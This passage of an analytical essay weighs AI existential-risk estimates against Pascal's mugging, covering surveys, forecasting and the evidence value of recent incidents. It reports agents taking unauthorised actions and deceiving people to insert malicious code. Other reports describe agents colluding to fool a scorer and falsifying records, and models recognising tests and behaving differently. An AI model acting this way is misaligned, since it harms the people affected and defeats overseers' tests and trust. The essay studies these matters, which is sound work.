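Carlsmith agrees that his total is a lower bound, since a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, even without a strong incentive. But counting alternative routes can inflate the estimate, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes. If a pessimist lists twenty independent routes to disaster and gives each a modest-sounding 5%, the chance of at least one comes to 64%.

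Some commenters objected to Yudkowsky's use of the word "fallacy" because it lets people dismiss a chain of probabilities without finding a mistake in it. One of them, who had taken part in a forecasting project, recalled that its best forecasters broke questions into steps all the time. Breaking questions into steps seems to me a sound method, so long as the forecaster also estimates the conclusion directly and compares the two estimates.

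*Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* compares forecasters' estimates of the overall risk with their estimates for the argument's six premises. In May 2023, a group of forecasters with strong track records put the overall risk at 1%, while their median estimates for the six premises multiply to about 0.2%. Part of the gap may arise because the product of the medians need not equal the median of the forecasters' individual products. A fivefold error matters to a government setting a budget, but even 0.2% is 20 trillion times Pascal's credence.

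### A chain with a donor at the end

Carlsmith's total is a baseline risk, whereas Pascal's one in 10^16 is the chance that paying gets him anything. An older estimate goes a step further, to the effect of the work itself. It comes from a video talk that people discussed as a case for supporting MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded. The speaker gave an 80% chance that someone eventually builds AI, an 80% chance that AI without safeguards kills us, a 40% chance that we manage to create safeguards, and a 30% chance that current work is the reason we manage:

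0.8 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 ≈ 0.077

Yudkowsky rounded this down to 7%. He didn't necessarily agree with the figure, but he said that sane people act on such odds whenever they start an internet company. He was suspicious of how moderate the numbers looked. He thought 80% was low for AI ever arriving, and 20% was surprisingly optimistic for surviving AI without safeguards. He thought even the 30% was arguably too low, because hardly anyone else had been working on the problem, so any later success would probably owe something to MIRI.

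A critic replied that it isn't enough for humanity's survival to owe something to MIRI. The donor needs a 30% chance that humanity dies without his chosen organisation and survives with it, and the critic didn't believe any donor could be that confident.

The critic is right about what the donor's calculation requires, and this objection matters far more than Yudkowsky's. Raising both of the 80% figures to 99% increases the total from 7.7% to about 12%. If we instead replace the 30% with a one in a million chance that a particular donation makes the difference, the total falls to about one in four million. Little evidence supports either 30% or one in a million, since both depend on what would have happened otherwise, but the chain at least lets the donor see that this estimate is the problem.

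### A blueprint from the Seventh Dimension

We can use the swap test to see how much describing a mechanism supports a claim. Suppose the mugger gives Pascal a 600-page blueprint of the machine that will produce his extra days of life. It describes six stages and gives each a probability, and the probabilities multiply to 5%. The machine is in the Seventh Dimension, so Pascal can't inspect it. He should still refuse to pay, because every figure in the blueprint comes from the mugger, who wants his money.

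If the first hundred pages accurately explained how lenses work, Pascal could confirm all of it, but that wouldn't help much because a swindler can copy a textbook. The research that Balfour's stranger hands over is also genuine, but Pascal can't learn from it whether anyone is about to release a plague.

The blueprint would be useful if it let Pascal test a part he doubted. Pascal built one of the first mechanical calculators, so he might be able to assemble a small device from the instructions. If the device did something that no known science could explain, he should start to take the rest of the blueprint more seriously.

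We can also remove the steps from the AI argument and leave only an expert who says that AI will probably kill everyone. His listeners would then have to judge the claim by his reputation and motives. A mechanism helps when people can assess its doubtful steps without relying on the speaker's word, which they can do for some steps of the AI argument but not for others.

### The steps that nobody can check yet

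Researchers can study alignment in existing systems, but they can't yet test their methods on much more capable ones. Even if they could, good behaviour in a test might not show that the methods had worked. Carlsmith points out that a system with long-term goals could behave well for as long as it expected people to catch and correct bad behaviour. Hadshar's list includes the claim that some systems will know whether they are in training or in use, which would make such tests harder to interpret. No one has closed Thorstad's gap by showing that the goals of future systems would be bad enough to make them seek power over everyone.

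Disempowerment is even harder to assess. It depends on how governments, companies and other AI systems would respond to a crisis that has never happened, and Carlsmith says such scenarios are difficult to analyse in any detail. His estimate of 40% is 80 times Thorstad's 0.5%, and it isn't clear what experiment could bring the two estimates closer.

The catastrophe premise is partly a moral judgment. Carlsmith gives it 95% and the forecasters gave it 40%, and some of that difference may come from disagreement about what makes a future good. Someone who counts only people alive now needs a different final step, the probability that disempowerment would kill those people, because they could lose power and go on living. Carlsmith doesn't estimate that probability.

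## Whether separate people reach similar estimates

In Pascal's mugging, Pascal guesses how likely the mugger's claim is, and no third person looks into it. Thousands of people have estimated the risk from AI, and their estimates have to cover steps that nobody can check yet. Agreement among them would be some evidence that the estimates are about right if people reached them separately, but very little evidence if people took them from one another.

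### What researchers and forecasters say

The best-known surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. Its lead researcher, Katja Grace, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that she ran them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the latest round, in December 2024, her team sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in five leading AI conferences and one journal the year before. About 10% replied, and the team had 1,580 respondents after removing people it had invited by mistake. It published the results only in September 2026, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the main figures.

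Respondents to one question estimated how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. When the team pooled three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. The question includes outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose power, so the median is not an estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone.

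The Forecasting Research Institute asks about more specific events, surveying both experts and superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting contests. In its 2022 tournament, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* puts the tournament's figure for extinction from AI near 3%. That is presumably the experts' figure, since the median superforecaster gave only 1% for all causes combined.

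The institute now also runs a standing panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). In May and June 2026 it asked the panel how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it can by then match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work. The 10% threshold is about 800 million deaths, which is much lower than extinction.

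*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used an even lower threshold for catastrophe: a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Its 272 experts thought that 18 of 24 risks from AI each had more than a 10% chance of reaching that threshold by 2030.

Researchers who answer the same question still disagree widely. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania notes that a quarter of respondents to the December 2024 survey put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 1% or less, and a quarter put it at 25% or more. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything, and asks what a non-expert is supposed to do with such numbers. He seems right about a non-expert who wants a precise figure, but at either 1% or 25% the risk would not be as remote as the mugger's magic.

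### How a thousand people can count as three

Averaging many estimates helps when people make different mistakes, because the guesses that are too high offset the ones that are too low. It does nothing about a mistake that everyone makes. Suppose n people are equally accurate, and the errors of any two of them have correlation r, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The average of their estimates is then only as accurate as the average from this many people with unrelated errors:

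effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 1,000 people and a correlation of 0.3, this is 1,000 / (1 + 299.7), or about 3.3.

| Correlation of errors (r) | Effective number from 10 people | Effective number from 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If r is the correlation between people's estimates, the effective number of independent estimates never exceeds 1/r, however many people we ask. At a correlation of 0.3, ten people's estimates are equivalent to 2.7 independent ones, and asking another 990 people adds less than one more.

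Nobody knows how correlated people's errors are when they estimate the risk of AI catastrophe, because measuring those errors would require knowing the right answer. We can't work out the correlation from how much people disagree, either. If a thousand people set their watches by a town clock that is an hour fast, and each is careless by a few minutes, the watches will show slightly different times but all will be about an hour wrong. Similarly, the spread between 1% and 25% reflects only the errors that researchers don't share, so their estimates could all be too high or all too low.

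### Where shared errors come from

People who think about AI risk tend to read the same books and essays, and they know each other's estimates. Participants in the 2022 tournament received background material on AI that listed earlier forecasts and expert surveys. This is a sensible way to inform people, but it makes their estimates partly copies of older ones.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes what may be an extreme case of agreement between estimates that are not independent. Researchers put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models from 33 developers and got an answer of 10%, the same as the median answer of human researchers in December 2024. Hardly anyone would count this as 241 confirmations, because developers train their models on much the same text, including what people have written about p(doom).

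People also choose careers based on their beliefs about AI. As Thing of Things points out, someone who looks at the evidence and expects AI to cause extinction gets a job trying to prevent it, while someone who expects it only to automate software engineering does something else. The people working on the danger would therefore be worried even if the evidence for it were weak. Being around each other may also skew their sense of what counts as a moderate estimate, since a 50% chance of extinction sounds moderate next to 99%.

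A public event at Harvard gives an idea of how large this effect can be. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience, before hearing anything, put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 50.5% on average. AI researchers had given a mean of 16.2% on a similar question in 2023. Self-selection probably explains much of the gap, but not all of it, because the audience answered a slightly differently worded question more than two years later and chose bands instead of exact figures.

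We should be at least as careful with the figures that insiders give in interviews. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report, describes interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit group that warns about AI. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about half. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more, which he himself called absurdly high. Palisade admits that it found people through its own contacts and that those who agreed to be interviewed mostly had something to say.

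The AI Impacts survey avoids some of this because it invites everyone who published in the chosen venues, not just those who work on safety. But researchers still decide whether to reply. A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), which presents the 2023 results, objected that only 15% had responded and that people who don't worry about AI may not have opened the invitation. The organisers had found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. That makes bias less likely on traits they could observe, such as where people work, but they couldn't observe how worried the non-respondents were.

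There is a limit to how much non-response could have raised the mean. In the latest survey, about one in ten of the researchers invited replied, and their mean estimate was about 18%. If all the others would have answered zero, the mean for everyone invited would still be about 1.8%. But the median would be zero, so in that extreme case it would be wrong to say that the typical AI researcher sees a serious risk.

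The sample may also be missing some of the most worried people. Portfolio notes that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less in these venues than they used to. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also warns that surveys of AI researchers may overrepresent people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Such people would expect more powerful machines, which could make them more hopeful or more afraid.

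Round numbers make people's answers look more alike than their opinions are. Someone who feels that the risk is "small but real" may write 5% or 10%, and hardly anyone writes 7.3%. Rounding also affects comparisons over time. The median in the AI Impacts survey doubled from 5% to 10% between 2023 and 2024, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. If many people answer exactly 5% or 10%, the median can jump from one to the other when a modest number of them change their answers.

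The wording can matter even more. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in the 2023 round. The mean answer to the question about extinction and disempowerment was 16.2%. Another question asked respondents to divide their probability among five long-run outcomes of machines that outperform humans at every task. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives a mean of only 9% for the worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The two questions aren't quite equivalent, but one would expect the figures to be closer.

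The Forecasting Research Institute found a far bigger effect when it surveyed the public. The median estimate of existential risk was 5% under one wording and one in 15 million under another, which asked for odds instead of percentages and gave different examples. Experts' answers presumably depend less on the wording, because they have thought about the subject before. But someone asked for a percentage is unlikely to write 0.0000067%, so surveys that ask for percentages poorly distinguish a risk of one in a thousand from a risk of one in a million.

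### Sceptics and worriers in one room

If the two sides disagreed because one hadn't heard the other's arguments, they could settle it by talking. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt to do this with 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned side, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical side, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

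The two sides spent weeks exchanging arguments and looking for near-term events that would change their minds. Neither moved substantially towards the other, and their median estimates stayed more than a hundredfold apart. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to the attention that policymakers and the public had started to pay to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4. They could have learned about that attention without meeting a sceptic.

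Part of the gap came from the institute's definition, which counted only extinction or a collapse lasting a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or an economy a small fraction of today's. When the institute asked about more than 60% of humanity dying within five years, the concerned median was 32% and the sceptical median was 1%. The medians still differed by a factor of about 30, compared with about 170 under the stricter definition. The sceptics evidently doubted that AI would cause a disaster on this scale, and doubted even more that any disaster would end humanity.

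The two groups' failure to agree suggests that they were not making all the same mistakes. We learn more from the sceptics' estimate of 0.12% than we would from the estimates of another 11 worried experts, because the sceptics had spent weeks hearing the other side's best arguments and still thought the risk was small.

The experiment had only 22 participants, whom the institute chose because they disagreed, so it can't show how common either view is. But it shows that a well-informed person can remain sceptical after a long discussion and still think catastrophe is far more likely than the outcomes in Pascal's mugging.

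### Whether policy can rest on such numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor would say this supports their complaint that governments are being asked to act on guesses unsupported by past cases or established theory. Estimates do look very much like guesses when they depend on who comes to the event and how the question is worded.

A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't help much in judging their estimates of unlikely disasters. Suppose one forecaster tends to give such disasters a 1% chance and another gives the same ones 0.1%, and we watch 100 unrelated cases in which nothing happens. That outcome had a 37% chance if the first forecaster was right and a 90% chance if the second was, so after 100 cases the likelihood ratio is only about 2.5 in favour of the second. For human extinction, we can't collect a record like this, because nobody could observe an extinction and then use the result.

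Narayanan isn't against forecasting in general. He co-authored the paper by Murphy and colleagues, whose panel predicts, among other things, the share of American electricity that AI will use in 2030. Anyone will be able to check that forecast then, but the panel's forecasts about catastrophes by 2100 are harder to check.

A government that declines to estimate the risk and does nothing is still acting as if the risk were small enough to accept. Thing of Things argues that uncertainty about whether a technology will kill everyone is itself a reason for strict oversight, and compares those who want to wait for certainty to the people who used scientific doubt as an excuse to keep releasing chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The comparison is limited, because scientists could measure the ozone layer while people argued about it, and nobody can measure p(doom) in a similar way.

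A better reply is to ask whether the decision changes across the range of informed people's estimates. Suppose a $10 billion research programme would reduce the risk by a tenth. If the risk of losing eight billion people is 20%, the programme saves 160 million lives in expectation. If it is 0.12%, the programme saves 960,000, at a little over $10,000 each. If the programme works that well, both sides of the debate should want it. But a long halt to AI development might delay medical treatments and much else, which could be acceptable if the risk is 20% and excessive if it is 0.12%.

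AI researchers seem to divide in roughly this way. Portfolio reports that 72% of those in the December 2024 survey wanted more research on AI safety. But when asked what pace of development would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster, 34% slower and 29% the current pace.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore strong against drastic measures that depend on the exact number. It is weaker against a measure that makes sense at every estimate from 0.12% to 20%, even though it would waste money if the probability were zero. They could reply that the true probability may be outside this range, but it could be higher as well as lower.

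*Not Every Inconvenient Conclusion Is A Pascal's Wager* suggests, as a rule of thumb, that people who dismiss a risk above about one in 10,000 as a Pascal's mugging should seriously reconsider. It argues that nobody thinks Russian roulette is fine as long as the gun has more than ten chambers. The sceptics' estimate of 0.12% is 12 times the one-in-10,000 threshold. However, the rule applies to the probability of the danger, and a person's chance of averting it may be far below one in 10,000.

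A commenter under Hanania's article pointed out that some optimistic forecasters surely assume that governments will restrict AI before it becomes dangerous. Some experts on the institute's panel likewise expected smaller disasters to bring protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. Their estimates are therefore lower than the risk without new rules, and it would be a mistake to cite them as a reason not to regulate.

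### A crowd around the mugger

Suppose Pascal asks a thousand bystanders how likely the mugger's story is to be true, and they know only what the mugger has just told them. If their average answer is 10%, Pascal has learned something about the bystanders, such as how gullible they are, but nothing about the Seventh Dimension. Their errors all come from the same source, so their estimates give him no more evidence for the story than the mugger's word already did.

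Pascal might instead hear from three people who have each checked something different. One has traced the mugger's earlier customers and found that they received what he promised. Another has searched him for a conjuror's tools and found none. A third has taken him to a laboratory, where he did something that no known force could explain. Pascal should take these three far more seriously than the thousand. Any one of them might be wrong, but it would be a strange coincidence if all three had made mistakes that supported the mugger's claim.

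We can also apply the bystander example to AI. If all 1,489 researchers had formed their opinion by reading the same essay by Yudkowsky, a government that wanted to know the risk could read the essay and ignore the survey.

The real AI researchers resemble the three investigators on some steps of the argument and the bystanders on others. They have built and tested many different systems, so their opinions about what machines can do, and how often machines do things their developers didn't intend, rest on a lot of separate experience. Hardly anyone has comparable experience of whether a much more capable system would try to take power from humanity, or whether people would stop it in time. Most respondents are weighing the same few arguments on those steps, so a thousand of their answers may well provide only as much evidence as three or four independent ones.

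A sceptic should therefore not accept the survey's 10% just because many people took part. But to treat AI like the mugger, a sceptic needs a probability about 12 trillion times lower than the one given by forecasters the institute picked for their doubts. The possibility of shared errors is no reason to think those forecasters were wrong by that much.

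## Whether evidence can arrive before the decision

Bostrom's mugger wants the wallet tonight, and Pascal can't learn anything more about him before deciding. Pascal can easily test the mugger's first offer, to return double the money tomorrow, but only after handing over the wallet.

Suppose Pascal first asks to see a small piece of magic. A swindler would almost certainly fail to perform it. If a genuine magician would perform it half the time and refuse otherwise, a refusal only halves Pascal's credence, from 10^-16 to 5 × 10^-17. The promise of 10^18 happy days is then worth 50 happy days in expectation, and the wallet is worth one, so paying still has the higher expected value. A refusal makes paying a bad deal only if a genuine magician would perform more than 99% of the time. Even then, the mugger can raise his promise and ask again.

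### Paying a little to find out

At less extreme odds, even a mediocre test can change a decision. Suppose a safety rule costs 100 units and would prevent a loss of 2,000 units if a certain danger is real. The rule is worth adopting if the chance of that is above 5%, but a government puts it at 4%. For one unit, the government can run a test that comes back positive 60% of the time if the danger is real and 20% if it isn't.

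A bad result raises the government's credence from 4% to about 11%. The rule then prevents an expected loss of 222 units, for a net gain of 122. A good result lowers the credence to about 2%, and the government keeps its money. The chance of a bad result is 21.6%, so the test is worth

0.216 × 122 ≈ 26 units

This assumes the rule works just as well after the test. If the delay halves the loss the rule can prevent, the test is worth only about 2.4 units, and a longer delay may make it worth nothing.

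People already seek information about AI in this way. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, METR called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would try to find out whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. That is a short delay when deciding on a long halt to AI development, but it could be too long when deciding whether to keep a particular model running.

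### What a finding can change

Nobody can observe the final catastrophe in advance. The fact that AI hasn't killed everyone yet is little evidence either way, because people who expect a catastrophe from more capable systems would also expect to be alive now. But several premises in Carlsmith's argument concern things researchers can partly observe in existing systems.

Suppose a finding has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of the danger being real. Someone who starts at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, moves to odds of 3 to 99, which is about 2.9%, while someone who starts at 10^-16 moves to 3 × 10^-16. Five independent findings of this strength would take the first person to about 71%, but the second would need 34 to get past even odds.

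Most findings bear on only one premise, which limits how much they can change the overall probability of catastrophe. Carlsmith assigned a 40% probability to the premise that safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive to deploy. A finding with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises that to 67%, and if his other figures stay the same, the probability of catastrophe rises from 5.1% to 8.6%. An equally strong finding against the premise lowers its probability to 18% and the probability of catastrophe to 2.3%. Even proof that the premise is true would raise the probability of catastrophe only to about 13%, because the systems would still have to seek power and defeat human attempts to stop them.

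### Agents that went beyond their task

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was running a computer security exercise when its security team noticed something wrong. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent deceived people to try to get malicious code into a public software project. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

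Of the ten runs that went wrong, nine were among the 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and one was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. None of the 44 runs with the other five models went wrong. These aren't 19 independent pieces of evidence, because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and used what it had left behind.

The finding supports the premise that ordinary training doesn't reliably produce systems that stay within the limits people intend. AISI hadn't told the agents not to deceive anyone, because it was unclear whether models trained to behave well needed such an instruction. But it had switched off the developers' filters and given the agents access to the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task look impossible to complete legitimately, though some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. AISI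 can't yet say how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

The Hugging Face attack involved many more agents. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might not be trustworthy, spent six days at OpenAI investigating it for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). According to Greenblatt's summary (2026), about 1,200 agents were supposed to be working separately on tests of hacking ability, but they set up an unauthorised message board and used it to help each other cheat. About 700 joined the attack, most commonly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. More than 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts OpenAI supplied contained deliberately falsified records of what an agent had done.

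This bears on the premises about both power-seeking and alignment, because the agents gained access nobody had given them and used it for aims nobody had intended. It also suggests that separating agents may not stop them from cooperating. But the agents were trying to score well on a test, which is very different from trying to rule people. Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, and the falsified records the investigators saw were small trials that were easy to notice.

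In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writes that she had expected to find a few agents that had broken out separately. She says that, compared with the cheating researchers had documented six months earlier, the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way" to AI taking over. She is thinking of how many agents took part, how well they cooperated, and how long and ambitious their projects were. A commenter suggested a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to finish its task and found that hiding information helped. That would explain the motive, but it isn't very reassuring, since a capable system could do great damage that way.

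Cotra's "50%" describes the distance to a takeover, not a probability, and nobody has a scale for measuring that distance. A reader who shares her alarm may multiply the odds of a takeover by ten, and one who blames the unusual conditions may multiply them by 1.5. Starting from a probability of 1%, they would end up at about 9% and 1.5%, respectively.

### Failures that researchers could fix

Other findings from the same summer suggest that alignment may be easier than Carlsmith feared. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner used AI agents to look for ways to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, power-seeking, and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong). For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method,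 trained a model with it for about half an hour, checked the scores and tried again.

The researchers kept one test for each failure hidden from the agents. On all ten, the highest-scoring method did better than no extra training. The researchers then applied a leading method for each failure to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the gains carried over. They also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to spend up to eight hours each on an idea. These ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison was uneven because only the agents could learn from their results. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have done well by luck.

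In another trial, an agent worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a large commercial model, before most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the agent's best version scored 65% on a behavioural audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

If agents can fix problems this cheaply, the premise that alignment is difficult becomes less likely. But the agents need a test that detects the problem, and Chen and colleagues point out that no such test exists for new or rare failures. They also didn't check whether the improvements survive long training on other tasks. The automated researchers had some of the faults they were supposed to fix, and 39 of their 1,601 attempts (2.4%) involved cheating. None of those attempts produced the methods the paper reports, but Chen and colleagues warn that an agent more determined to cheat might have been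 harder to catch. Two of the three human researchers are affiliated with Anthropic, which would benefit if this kind of work succeeded.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is also fairly reassuring. It argues that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that undetected severe misalignment across a model's behaviour is very unlikely. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) questioned the method but agreed that the risk was low, according to Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The reviewers worked only from the company's report, described their review as relatively lightweight, and had to accept that Anthropic could veto publication, although it removed nothing.

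These ratings can go up as well as down. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 repeated the company's judgement that Fable 5, then its most capable generally available model, posed "very low" alignment risk. By November, the company rated the risk from the newer Mythos 5.2 as "low". Zvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* tentatively accepts that rating but raises a concern about the company's method. Anthropic starts from its previous argument and considers what has changed, so it might excuse each small change and keep the conclusion after the argument no longer supports it. Anthropic conceded that the new model's abilities had weakened several of its supporting claims, but said that the remaining evidence was more than enough.

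The ratings apply to particular models under particular safeguards, while Carlsmith's premises cover everything people build by 2070. A low rating for Mythos 5.2 is therefore a good reason to worry less about that model, but only a weak reason to worry less about its successors.

### When the model knows it is a test

A good result is less reassuring if the model can detect tests. Suppose a dangerous model misbehaves in 30% of tests and a safe one in 10%, and our initial credence that a particular model is dangerous is 10%. Bad behaviour in a test raises that credence to 25%, and good behaviour lowers it to 8%.

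Now suppose the dangerous model recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves in those as a safe model would. It then misbehaves in only 12% of tests. Good behaviour in one test lowers our credence that the model is dangerous from 10% to 9.8%, and bad behaviour raises it to only 11.8%. A researcher who ran the test a few times and saw nothing wrong would learn almost nothing.

This problem seems to be growing. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* notes that OpenAI reported more signs of test recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor. Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation of its risk assessment that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. The LessWrong analysis *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic's "very low" verdict on an earlier model was more confident in places than its methods justified, but adds that this doesn't show the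 model is unsafe.

Discounting good results makes sense, but if pessimists treat bad behaviour as evidence of danger and good behaviour as pretence, it is fair to ask whether anything could change their minds.

### The charge that doom is unfalsifiable

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu develop this objection in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). They run Mechanize, an AI company, and say their critics accuse them of doing work that will destroy the world. They criticize the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that current training methods produce machines with alien goals, which will kill everyone once they are powerful enough.

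Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory that also makes predictions about weaker systems, so that people can test it now. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares cite bad behaviour by existing models, such as blackmail in experiments and cheating on programming tasks. Barnett and colleagues reply that these are human vices, not alien ones, and that most models rarely show them. They also object to treating friendly behaviour as a mask. A colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe this without specific evidence.

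The rules of probability support part of their complaint. If bad behaviour would raise someone's estimate of the danger, good behaviour has to lower it, at least slightly. In the first version of the example above, bad behaviour had a 12% chance of occurring and good behaviour an 88% chance. The average of the two later estimates, weighted by those chances, is

0.12 × 25% + 0.88 × 8% ≈ 10%

which is the estimate we started with. People who raise their estimate after every incident and never lower it after an uneventful month are making a mistake, although many uneventful months may be needed to offset one serious incident.

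The cookie analogy is weaker. We trust a colleague partly because we know a lot about people and how rarely they poison each other. We have much less experience with capable AI agents, some of it from July 2026. AI agents are also trained by adjusting them when they seem unfriendly, which probably isn't how the colleague became friendly.

We can also test the objection by listing observations that ought to lower an estimate like Carlsmith's.

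| Observation | Premise it would weaken |
|---|---|
| Companies replace agents that plan with specialised tools, and lose little by it | Incentives |
| Investigators trace an incident to certain training runs, and later models trained without them don't repeat it | Alignment difficulty |
| Fixes found on small models still work on far more capable ones after long training on other tasks | Alignment difficulty |
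| More capable models overstep their instructions less often, in tests they can't tell from real work | Power-seeking |
| Agents attempt sabotage as they grow more capable, and people keep stopping them easily | Disempowerment |

All of these could happen well before a catastrophe, and the work by Chen and colleagues is a first step towards the third. Some current evidence points the other way. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow, and that only human vigilance prevented a worse outcome. It also says that this kind of goal-directed deception was largely theoretical until recently, so people who had expected it on theoretical grounds were making a prediction that could have turned out wrong.

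The charge of unfalsifiability is stronger against Yudkowsky and Soares, who are nearly certain of disaster. If dangerous and harmless systems would look alike until it was too late, we couldn't tell from today's evidence which kind we were building. That would be a reason to distrust anyone who was nearly sure of the outcome, whether they expected disaster or safety, and it would apply equally to both.

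### Small probabilities with weak support

In the essay comparing existential risk to engine failure, Lewis suggests that we need not worry about Pascal's mugging when a probability is at least one in a million. Chappell replied that much smaller probabilities can also be worth taking seriously if they are well supported. A voter in a very large election has a tiny chance of deciding the result, but that result affects a correspondingly large number of people, and we understand how votes decide elections. Astronomers might also have good statistical evidence that a new tracking programme has a one in a trillion chance of saving humanity from an asteroid, and Chappell thinks we should take that calculation at face value. He proposes that a tiny probability is Pascalian only if it lacks robust support, meaning it is more or less made up and could easily be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

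Lewis agreed that the strength of the evidence matters, but thought it should change the probability estimate itself. He said that someone who finds the case for AI risk outlandish can reduce the estimate, perhaps by orders of magnitude, and should then act on the reduced figure as on any other. Suppose someone hears that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone and divides this by a thousand because the evidence is so poor. The result, one in 10,000, is still a hundred times Lewis's threshold, and with eight billion people alive it amounts to 800,000 expected deaths.

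Lewis's approach supports sceptics less than it seems to. Suppose I think a risk is equally likely to be one in a thousand or one in a billion. My overall probability is the average, about one in 2,000, so allowing that the higher figure may be a million times too high only halves my estimate. To get down to around one in a billion, I would have to be almost certain that the higher figure is wrong, and weak evidence can't make me that certain.

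But Chappell's distinction still helps us decide whether to look for more evidence. The astronomers have little to gain by waiting, because another night of observation would hardly change their estimate of one in a trillion. A guess about AI, however, might change a great deal after a good investigation. Weak support for an estimate is therefore a reason to spend money on tests before spending much more on a remedy, if there is time.

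### How long the tests can go on

Yudkowsky and Soares think the evidence may not arrive in time. In a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, they argue that engineers can test their ideas only while AI is too weak to escape or resist correction. After that, the ideas have to work the first time. Barnett and colleagues answer that there is a large middle ground between AI that weak and AI that can conquer the world. They compare it to the position of Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but can't conquer the world. They expect AI systems to spend time in a similar position, where people can notice problems and correct them. They point out that language models became much more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because developers released them, saw what went wrong and fixed it.

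The incidents of July 2026 partly fit this account. Agents took unauthorised actions, people found out, and AISI is now restricting internet access and building monitoring that can block an agent during a test. In September, OpenAI began publishing regular reports of such behaviour, starting with six, under *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Each incident discovered and reported gives developers and governments more evidence.

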